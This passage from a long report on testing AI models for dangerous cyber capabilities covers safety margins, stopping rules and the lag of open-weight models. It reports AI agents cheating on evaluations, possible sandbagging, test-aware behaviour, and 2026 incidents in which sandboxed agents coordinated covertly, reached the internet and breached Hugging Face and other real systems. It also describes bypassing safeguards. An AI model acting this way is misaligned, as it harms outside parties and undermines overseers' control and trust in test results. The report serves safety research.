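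The 36-point gain doesn't mean that a good scaffold would add as much to Astra's performance on dangerous tasks. The two settings are standard in ChatGPT and Codex, so the second harness restored the conditions under which people normally use the model. Adding them wouldn't improve results on a cyber test that already has them, and AISI's large-budget tests do let models summarise their earlier work. The games also have fixed rules, a definite goal and immediate feedback, and ARC Prize itself says that they don't represent the complexity of the real world. For example, a company's network has people defending it, and it may take weeks to find out that a biology experiment has failed.

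The comparison is still a warning for anyone designing a dangerous-capability test. A long attack depends on remembering which routes have failed, so a test that discards the model's reasoning could understate the danger just as badly. Attackers using the ordinary product, which keeps the model's reasoning, would have an advantage that the testers lacked.

### Little left to gain, or a gap that reopens?

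This evidence can be read to mean that outsiders can add little to a model that has had competent post-training. METR's improvements to GPT-4 were too small to distinguish from chance, and OpenAI's own specialists could barely improve gpt-oss at hacking. Larger budgets barely raised scores on SWE-Bench Pro or HealthBench. If so, a careful developer can test a model once and expect the result to hold, within a modest margin.

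The other reading is that each new base model reopens the gap, because better models can use tools, scaffolds and budgets that didn't help earlier models. Davidson and colleagues noticed in 2023 that larger models often gained more from such methods. Goemans and colleagues expect basic tools to matter less as models improve, but complex arrangements of agents to matter more. Ruiloba Portilla's comparison of the two gpt-oss models partly fits this reading. On a scientific coding benchmark, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token as the smaller one, but on an easier benchmark the smaller model gained more.

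The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because most of their evidence concerns different kinds of effort. The small gains came mainly from outsiders' further training and from scaffold improvements on older models, while the large ones came mainly from longer working time and better memory on newer models. In cyber security, the evidence that the gap reopens is now stronger, since every model was still improving at 50 million tokens on AISI's capture-the-flag exercises. But a developer can close much of that gap itself by testing with a large budget, at tens of dollars per attempt. That would leave the gain from methods nobody has thought of yet, which neither METR's study nor OpenAI's could measure.

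A repeated experiment could distinguish between the two readings. For each new model, the developer would record the best score it could get on a set of dangerous tasks, using a helpful-only version, a good scaffold and a large budget. Independent teams with fixed resources would then try to beat that score at release, and again six and twelve months later, when they could use newly published methods. Small gains in every generation would support the first reading, while gains that stayed large or grew would support the second. The baseline has to be the developer's best score, because a comparison with its default settings would count ordinary product features as discoveries.

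To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 38%, the experiment would need about 550 tasks for each score if the two agents attempted different tasks. It would need fewer if they attempted the same ones. An easier first step would be to repeat OpenAI's cyber tests on gpt-oss with the best scaffolds of 2026. Any gain would be what a year of new methods had added to the unchanged model.

### Forecasts and safety margins

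A developer that can't measure future gains might still allow for them. Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, applying protections at a capability level below the one considered dangerous. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and treated the threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks. METR proposed its own margin for the same reason and ran the GPT-4 study partly to find out how large that margin should be.

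Gains from extra computing are the easiest to forecast. If the score rises by g points for every tenfold increase in tokens, then

score with budget B = score with budget B₀ + g × log₁₀(B / B₀)

Suppose a model scores 30% with 10 million tokens, gains 10 points per tenfold increase, and would be dangerous at 45%. The developer has a margin of 15 points. An attacker would use it up with about 316 million tokens, according to the formula, which would cost less than $400 per attempt at the rate of AISI's most expensive attempts. The margin would protect against almost nobody, so a developer should express it in money and time as well as in points. The formula can overestimate the attacker's score if scores level off, as HealthBench's did, or underestimate it if a better scaffold lifts the whole curve.

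Gains from new methods are much harder to predict. Eli and Joel, working on risk assessment for SaferAI, extended the figures of Davidson and colleagues to estimate how fast such gains grow over time. Their estimates were very rough, and they concluded that the existing data were insufficient. They call for experiments on how well different methods combine, and for tests on dangerous tasks instead of average benchmarks. Goemans and colleagues also think it is difficult, for now, to base safety decisions on forecasts.

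How much a margin has to cover depends on who controls the model. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the margin only has to last until the next round of tests. Davidson and colleagues add that a developer who monitors how people use the model, and can restrict risky uses, may need a smaller margin. But the newer version of Mythos Preview shows that capability can rise noticeably between tests. An open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw after release, needs a margin for everything anyone might add to it later. We can't tell from the existing data how large that margin should be.

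## What quick tests can miss, and the harm they can do

Testers can stop sooner when a model succeeds than when it fails. If a model breaks into a well-defended test network and they confirm that it did so by its own skill, they know it has that capability, and the developer can start adding safeguards the same day. If the model fails, they have learned much less, because they may have searched badly and missed the capability.

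### When to stop testing

Suppose experts put the chance that a new model is above the danger threshold at 30%. A quick test catches half of the models that are above it and wrongly flags 1% of those that aren't. After each result, the chance that the model is dangerous becomes

positive result: 0.3 × 0.5 / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.01) ≈ 96%

negative result: 0.3 × 0.5 / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.99) ≈ 18%

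The positive result makes it almost certain that the model is dangerous, even though the test was poor. The negative result only lowers that chance from 30% to 18%. If a thorough search that catches 95% of dangerous models found nothing, the chance would fall to about 2%.

The positive result is this strong only if false alarms are rare. If the test wrongly flagged 10% of safe models, a positive result would mean a 68% chance that the model is dangerous. False alarms do happen, because models cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests, and warns that a model may seem to have a skill when it has exploited a flaw in the task. Asking the model whether it cheated doesn't settle the question. According to CyberScoop, AISI found that the five OpenAI and Anthropic models in the study didn't reliably admit to cheating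 and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has built a tool that searches the records of its past tests for cheating. Testers can check a single success by reading the record of the run, closing any loophole and repeating the task, which is much less work than looking for everything a model might be able to do.

These differences lead to a stopping rule with two branches:

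- After a confirmed success above the danger threshold, stop and act.
- After a failure, continue until further effort of several kinds no longer raises the score, then add a safety margin.

Testers need to use several methods because repeating one method repeats its mistakes. Suppose they run four searches, each with an even chance of catching a dangerous model. If the searches fail for unrelated reasons, four negative results lower the chance that the model is dangerous to about 3%. If all four use the same unsuitable scaffold, the chance may stay near 18%. A developer could therefore require, for example, that a tenfold larger token budget, a scaffold from a separate team and a round of fine-tuning each add no more than two points to the model's score.

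A model whose score is stuck at zero may still be getting closer to success, so the score doesn't count as having levelled off. To detect this progress, testers need easier versions of the task or credit for partial progress. AISI's 32-step network attack gives partial credit by counting the steps a model completes, even if it can't finish.

The first branch settles only whether the safeguards for that threshold are necessary. Testers may still have to find out whether the model has crossed a higher threshold, or which weaknesses external defenders should fix, but the safeguards can be applied before that work is done.

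### How a dangerous model can look safe

Testers often don't have enough time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra's biology skills before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, then got only four. According to a voluntary standard adopted by several testing organisations, an independent test often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside testers often get just 10 to 14 days' notice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blames the companies' bargaining power and wants laws that require outside testing. A danger found in such a short test is as valid as one found in a longer test, but if the test finds nothing, most of the work under the second branch of the rule remains to be done.

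Unsuitable tools can waste even a generous amount of time, as when the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move.

The test may also differ from the real task. Barnett and Thiergart explain that if a model answers 60% of a standard set of security questions correctly, testers can expect a similar score on other questions from that set. But attackers aren't limited to that set, and can look for a target that suits the model or use an approach that the test rules out. Tests can also overstate capability, since a model that does well on tidy exercises may fail in a messier setting. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results mean much outside the settings where testers obtained them.

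A model may also recognise that it is in a test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best public model in June 2026, reason about the test environment while being tested. Recognising tests makes it possible for a model to hold back only in tests. But a model may recognise a test and still do its best, so recognition alone doesn't make a capability score wrong.

Redwood Research distinguishes deliberate sandbagging from two less worrying causes of a low score. Even a helpful-only model may retain some aversion to harmful tasks, or it may imitate what a person would do when a different approach would work better. Helpful-only training should remove the aversion if it includes some dangerous tasks, because the aversion will show up on those tasks too. Sandbagging is harder to remove if the model does it only on the few tasks that matter most.

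A developer can look for signs of sandbagging without any training by checking whether the model can think of sandbagging as a strategy, whether its scores fall below the trend of earlier models, and whether it fails easy tasks while passing harder ones. Redwood Research notes that sandbagging is hard to sustain, because underperformance on a few tasks stands out, and a model that underperforms on many has to resist the efforts of all the engineers trying to make it better at them. Sandbagging is easier on unusual skills, such as evading a monitor, because nobody knows what score to expect.

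When Redwood Research wrote this, it thought models could barely reason about deceiving their testers. That is less reassuring now, given what METR saw in GPT-5.6 Sol. There is still little sign that models hide skills to serve a long-term plan. Mallen told NPR that there is "pretty strong evidence" that current models don't game their tasks for any goal far beyond the task itself. For now, short testing schedules and poor tools probably cause falsely low scores more often than deliberate hiding does.

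### When fine-tuning removes underperformance

If a developer can't rule out sandbagging, it can fine-tune the model on the dangerous task and test it again. Redwood Research sets out three conditions under which this should work.

The first assumption is that a model that would underperform in the test also underperforms during training. Otherwise, training has no such behaviour to correct. This assumption can fail when there are few tasks. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five chosen at random and tests on the other five. If the model holds back on one task, there is a 50% chance that the task is left out of training. If it holds back on two, there is still a 22% chance that both are left out.

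Developers deliberately make the training tasks different from the test tasks, because training directly on the test could teach the model a skill it didn't have. But the more the tasks differ, the easier it is for a model to hold back only in the test. Even when the tasks match, a model may be able to tell human demonstrations from its own writing, and so imitate the demonstrations in training but still do badly when writing its own answers. Redwood Research suggests mixing human and model text unpredictably in the demonstrations, or checking whether the model predicts good answers much better than it writes them.

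The second condition is that the training penalises underperformance. Supervised fine-tuning therefore needs demonstrations at least as good as the model's best work, and reinforcement learning with human graders needs graders who can tell that work from something worse. People can make up for some lack of skill by taking more time, for example by spending a week judging what an agent did in five minutes. But a model's best approach may look nothing like a person's. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did, so a model that learned to imitate the experts might do worse than one that worked in its own way. Barnett and Thiergart add that people can't write training examples of an attack they haven't thought of.

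The third condition is that training removes whatever it penalises. This is reasonable to expect because "don't hold back" is a simple lesson, much like "don't refuse", which models learn after very few examples. One exception is underperformance so rare that it hardly affects training. If a model holds back on 5 of 1,000 tasks, correcting it raises the average score by at most half a percentage point, yet one of those five may be dangerous. Another exception is an ability that is hard to train directly, such as learning on the job over a month when the developer can only train on tasks lasting days. A very capable model might also interfere with its own training, though Redwood Research treats this as speculative for supervised fine-tuning.

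Reinforcement learning has an extra weakness because it can only reinforce what the model tries. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models that resisted elicitation by reinforcement learning, but supervised fine-tuning quickly recovered the hidden capabilities.

Password-locked models can show how well a testing team recovers hidden skills, but only skills that somebody has already seen the model display, because nobody can deliberately hide a skill that hasn't been found. Fine-tuning is therefore most trustworthy for familiar skills with good demonstrations and many similar tasks, such as exploiting known kinds of software flaw, and least trustworthy for new kinds of attack, where developers would most like a reliable answer.

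### Three estimates for one model

Sometimes testers have plenty of data and still can't get a usable estimate. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. The estimate therefore depended on how METR scored such attempts.

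| Scoring of attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and the interval in the middle row extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative about a capable model. Counting those attempts as successes gave an estimate far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

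None of these methods shows whether the model could have done the task honestly. A model that cheats may be unable to solve the task, or it may have found a quicker way to the reward. The cheating also matters for judging the risk of cyber attacks, because finding and exploiting a flaw in the test is a kind of hacking. Developers can close the loopholes and run the tasks again, but this takes time, and a model that is good at finding loopholes may find new ones.

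METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far beyond other leading models and couldn't fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores and on the long-term trend. This is reasonable evidence, but OpenAI supplied the scores, and a trend is least helpful when the concern is that a model has departed from it. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

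METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved. If OpenAI's monitoring caught this misbehavior, it would probably also catch something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR would be more worried if a future model seemed much better behaved, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

### Tests that reached real systems

To find a model's full capability, testers remove its safeguards, give it hard tasks and let it work for a long time. In 2026, models in such tests broke into other people's computers.

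The largest incident happened at OpenAI in July. Its agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, and each was supposed to work alone without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Between 10 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

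The agents were trying to pass their test. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to the exercises, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had found each answer. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the attack didn't improve their scores. METR's three investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read the records, so some details about the agents' motives may be revised.

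Unsolvable exercises seem to have contributed a great deal to the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and that these 198 made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed among themselves during the attack. Under the second branch of the stopping rule, testers put more effort into tasks that the model keeps failing, so they need to confirm first that those tasks have a solution. The check also improves the measurement. If all 198 exercises were impossible, a perfect model would score 78%, and a tester might mistake the missing 22% for a limit on its ability.

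ExploitGym was meant to measure what agents could do separately, but METR found that during the incident they reached milestones together that they couldn't have reached alone. An attacker could let agents cooperate from the start, so a test of isolated agents can understate the danger even when it runs as planned.

Anthropic's models caused smaller incidents. On 30 July, the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems in three cases during hacking exercises built by an outside partner. The instructions said there was no internet access, but someone had left it open by mistake. Anthropic said the two affected organisations it had reached hadn't noticed anything. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the exercise's fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed.

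These cases show that a model can also mistake the real world for a test. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic later reran parts of the episode with stronger hints that the systems were real, and the model generally carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards finishing its task. Audits before release hadn't pointed to misbehaviour this severe, partly because Anthropic had never tried an exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution.

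Government testers had an incident too. In tests covering seven models and 122 runs, AISI gave models internet access and switched off the developers' filters to measure what a capable attacker could do with them. During this work, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. AISI had a sound reason for the set-up, since a test without internet access could miss much of what an attacker would achieve. But providing internet access and removing filters also leaves fewer barriers between the model and other people's computers.

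### What haste in containment costs

OpenAI had several chances to stop the attack on Hugging Face in the weeks before it happened. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about the hacking tests, but the staff on duty advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal service and shut the service down. It made some repairs and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents were on the internet again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure to notice and act on several warnings, and OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some early signs.

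The halt that followed lasted much longer than the two days in July. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs on 19 July and blocked the test completely the next day. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the research model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. That run was still on hold on 26 August, more than five weeks after the tests stopped, and only some of the other paused research was slowly resuming.

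The incident doesn't account for all of this delay. OpenAI had also found signs that Astra, then unreleased, might have critical cyber skills, which would have called for stricter security anyway. A longer stop in early July might not have prevented the attack either, because the agents used unknown software flaws. But OpenAI already had a system that monitors models' written reasoning, and it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Such monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, but it needn't add weeks to a test.

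Anthropic also paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By 31 August, both kinds of cyber test had resumed, but some training tasks were still waiting for review. Before each test, outside testers must now confirm that the environment is sealed and the exercise can be solved. They must also tell the model what is off limits and monitor it throughout so they can end a run that goes out of bounds.

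Haste also caused errors in the investigation. Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, so it first used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 records. The search left out a set of records containing a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious. It also withdrew its early suggestion that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated.

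A developer can compare the time that precautions take with the time they are likely to save. Suppose checks take c days, and reduce the chance of an incident from q₀ to q₁, and an incident would stop testing for h days. The checks save time on average if

c < (q₀ − q₁) × h

In an invented example, an incident would set work back 30 days, and five days of checks cut its chance from 25% to 5%. The checks save six days on average, one more than they take. If the chance started at 10% and the checks still cut it to 5%, they would save only 1.5 days, so they would not be worth running on time alone. But this calculation leaves out the harm to companies like Hugging Face, which had no say in the risk.

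A halt can also reduce defenders' lead. While the tests are stopped, the developer learns little more about what its model can do, and OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

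## How long before attackers have the same capability

Attackers can get an upgraded model's capability by misusing the model on the developer's servers, by stealing its weights, or by waiting for an open-weight model that matches it. Each route has its own lead time L and attacker time A, and the defenders' deadline is the smallest of the three values of L + A. Researchers measured the wait for open-weight models several times in 2026. They know much less about how long it takes to misuse a hosted model, and there are no good public figures on theft.

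### Misuse of a hosted model

Attackers can open accounts on the day a developer releases a hosted model, so L is how long the developer kept the model private. Developers rarely publish this figure. The attacker time A covers getting past the safeguards as well as the attack itself.

AISI's experts found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system they tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but some systems took much more effort than others. Of two models released only six months apart, one took 40 times as much work to jailbreak as the other for some kinds of malicious request. If the easier model took 15 minutes, the harder one took ten hours. Most attackers are less skilled than AISI's experts and would need longer, but once somebody finds a jailbreak, others can copy it.

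The developer can also close accounts and block jailbreaks that it discovers. This seriously hinders an attacker who needs the model for months, but not one who needs it for an afternoon to write a single piece of attack software. For a skilled group planning a cyber attack, a reasonable guess is that L is a few weeks or months and A is days or weeks. It is only a guess because AISI measured effort in a test, and nobody has published how long real attackers take after a release.

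### Theft of the weights

A thief already inside the developer's network could copy a model on the day its training ends, which would reduce L to almost nothing. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) names competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves but doesn't estimate how soon any of them would succeed. RAND's five classes of attacker describe thieves' resources but don't cover how long a theft would take.

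The lack of a public record of such thefts is weak reassurance, because a successful thief has good reason to keep quiet. In the database of ordinary data breaches described earlier, victims of hacking took an average of 198 days to notice. A developer that took that long to notice a theft would spend more than six months planning as if it still had a lead over attackers.

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's monitors, but needs powerful computers to do so. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechInformed. At one byte per weight, it takes up 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. A state can easily obtain enough machines, so anyone planning for attacks by states should allow for an L of zero.

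### Why capabilities spread

An attacker who can neither misuse nor steal the best model can still wait for its equal. Pilz and colleagues explain why an equal tends to arrive. In their model, the performance p that a developer gets for an investment of i dollars is

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h converts dollars into computing operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Cheaper chips improve f_h, and better algorithms improve f_a. These improvements have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can afford it. For example, training a program to classify the photographs in a standard collection with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model than before, which benefits the biggest spenders too.

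How quickly a company can catch up with the leader depends on how much less it spends. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that AI chips doubled their operations per dollar every two years, and that better algorithms halved the computing needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, these would cut the cost of a given performance by a factor of about 3.6 each year. A company with half the leader's budget would then match the leader's model after six or seven months, and one with a tenth of the budget after about 22 months. By then the leader would have a better model. They conclude that the largest investors will usually reach a dangerous capability first, and that others will reach it later.

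This gives the leaders a head start only if they notice the capability, and Pilz and colleagues warn that they may not notice it before the model is widely available.

In their basic model, Pilz and colleagues assume that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from new techniques, and that people use only AI models they have trained themselves. They then relax these assumptions. Leaders have increased their spending faster than others and keep their best algorithms secret, so they can move further ahead even as older capabilities spread. But a single large company that publishes a model's weights gives its capabilities to everyone who couldn't have paid to train it. How soon attackers get a capability therefore depends mainly on how far the best open-weight developers trail the leaders, and on whether those developers keep publishing their weights.

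### AISI's measurement of the lag

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured this lag for two open-weight models: GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro. For each one, AISI looked for a closed model with similar results and counted the months between the two releases.

One part of the study used 70 narrow tasks in areas such as web exploitation, cryptography and taking programs apart to see how they work. AISI rated 18 as suitable for technical people without security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched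 Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other part used simulated networks, mainly The Last Ones, the 32-step attack described earlier. It covers about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It finished level with Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

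The headline lag of 4 to 7 months therefore describes GLM-5.2, the better of the two models. AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than narrow tasks. AISI also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain such a long plan.

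The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek runs got less far, so their price overstates the savings. But the open-weight models were also much cheaper on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could spend the savings on more attempts. Refusals were hardly an obstacle, since DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a task but complied when AISI asked again.

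### Newer open-weight models

Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K3 in the same month. In a joint test with AISI, CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, which Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to do about three months earlier. Its average was close to that of Opus 4.6, which had reached step 16 and was five months old. The lag therefore looks shorter when measured by the first complete attack (about three months) than by average performance (about five months).

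Kimi K3 was weaker at building exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. CAISI and AISI used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and measures how far it gets with each. The most severe outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The leading American models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none.

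Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 a month later, on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities, by having it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic then tested the model. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. An open-weight model had nearly matched Mythos Preview on this test within five months.

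Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3 for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, and has an interest in warning about open-weight rivals. But *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, their paper, also cites CAISI's separate finding that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks.

GLM-5.3 trails leading closed models by more on longer attacks. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multistage scenarios at least once, a record for an open-weight model. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that leading closed models had completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios in separate evaluations.

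Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index. On its general index, the best open-weight models released since January 2026 trailed closed models by four months on average, a gap similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates that estimate to May 2026 and lists an earlier one, from October 2025, of three months. The newest estimate, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is specific to cyber security and compares GLM-5.3 with the closed models on Epoch's cyber index.

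| Open-weight model | Test | Level it matched | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall capability | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | CAISI, average steps on The Last Ones | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 5 |
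| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Kumari, complete exploits on ExploitBench | Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 4 to 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry, cyber index | Closed models of early 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| Best open-weight models since January 2026 | Epoch AI, general index | Best closed models | 4 on average |

The estimates agree fairly well, considering how different the tests are. But CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in cyber security than in general capability, while Epoch's figures show the opposite for open-weight models. A developer therefore can't get an estimate for hacking by adjusting a general one by a fixed amount.

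### How long attackers need once the weights are public

L is only part of the deadline, but A can be very short for an experienced attacker. Kumari reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into a working exploit. This took eight hours of the model's time and 20 minutes of a person's attention, and cost $20.40. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into exploits before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

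Security researchers directed this work, and a novice might not have managed it. An exploit is also only part of an attack, since a criminal still has to lure victims to a malicious page and profit from the access. But a professional group already knows how to do that. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't. For such a group, A may be only days or weeks, so nearly all the defenders' time on this route has to come from L.

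Safeguards add little to A because attackers can get past them. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests with simple techniques, none of which worked on the protected Claude models. CAISI points out that even strong safeguards would not have lasted, because people can get around them when they run the model on their own machines. Defenders benefit from the same freedom, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July.

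### Is the lag a preparation time?

AISI describes the lag as a short window in which defenders can prepare. It measures the window from one public release to another, but a developer has its model before release and so has longer to prepare than its customers. If a developer finishes a model two months before release and an open-weight equal appears four months after release, the developer has had six months and a customer has had four. Selected partners with early access can have an amount of time in between. Anthropic gave trusted defenders restricted access to Mythos Preview, and they had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before GLM-5.3 arrived. Defenders get the full window only if the closed model's safeguards hold, since a successful jailbreak on release day would give attackers the capability that day.

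The true lag may be shorter than AISI's figure. AISI made no special effort to elicit the open-weight models' full capability, and says it probably underestimated them slightly. Even a small underestimate could matter, because AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task the best models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a better scaffold that let an open-weight model complete tasks 1.5 times as long would shorten the four-month lag by almost three months, and one that doubled the length would eliminate it.

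Defenders need to know when attackers will first be able to cause a particular kind of harm. Better elicitation of an open-weight model brings that date forward, whatever the closed models can do. This is true even if testers put the same extra work into the closed models and the comparison between models stays the same.

Two results suggest that the correction will be modest. When AISI compared models on its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, each open-weight model still matched the same closed ones. When OpenAI's specialists trained gpt-oss further, its cyber security capability improved very little. Neither result rules out a large gain from a new scaffold.

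Memorised answers could cause the opposite error, making a newer model's skill look closer to the frontier than it is. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. According to Help Net Security, code that the model remembered from training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs examined. Closed models also use remembered code, but a newer model may have seen more of the relevant code than the older one it is compared with.

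### When a closed model jumps ahead

An average lag is least reliable after a sudden advance, when defenders most need a forecast. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in building exploits. According to a summary of that analysis on the site jc-aiwiki, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend.

The usual lag gives two forecasts for such a model. If open-weight developers match every new model after 4 to 7 months, they should have caught up with Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. If they follow 4 to 7 months behind the long-term trend, they need another seven months to make up for the jump, and should catch up between March and June 2027. GLM-5.3's result on ExploitBench fits the earlier dates. Barry's broader index doesn't, because it puts GLM-5.3 six or seven months behind, level with models from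 January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared. AISI warned in July that it couldn't predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat the jump.

The delay depends heavily on what open-weight developers choose to train for. Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but poorly on exploits, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a possible reason. An American official has accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few examples of that skill. This explanation depends on the accusation, which is unproven. If it is right, a developer's safeguards also slow down rivals trying to copy a dangerous skill. Those safeguards didn't stop Z.ai, which had its model practise hacking directly.

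The lag also depends on whether and when companies release their models' weights, which nobody can forecast from benchmarks. Only a few companies publish the weights of models this capable. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3's weights private for a year, L would have been much longer for anyone who needed to run the model without supervision.

### Biology

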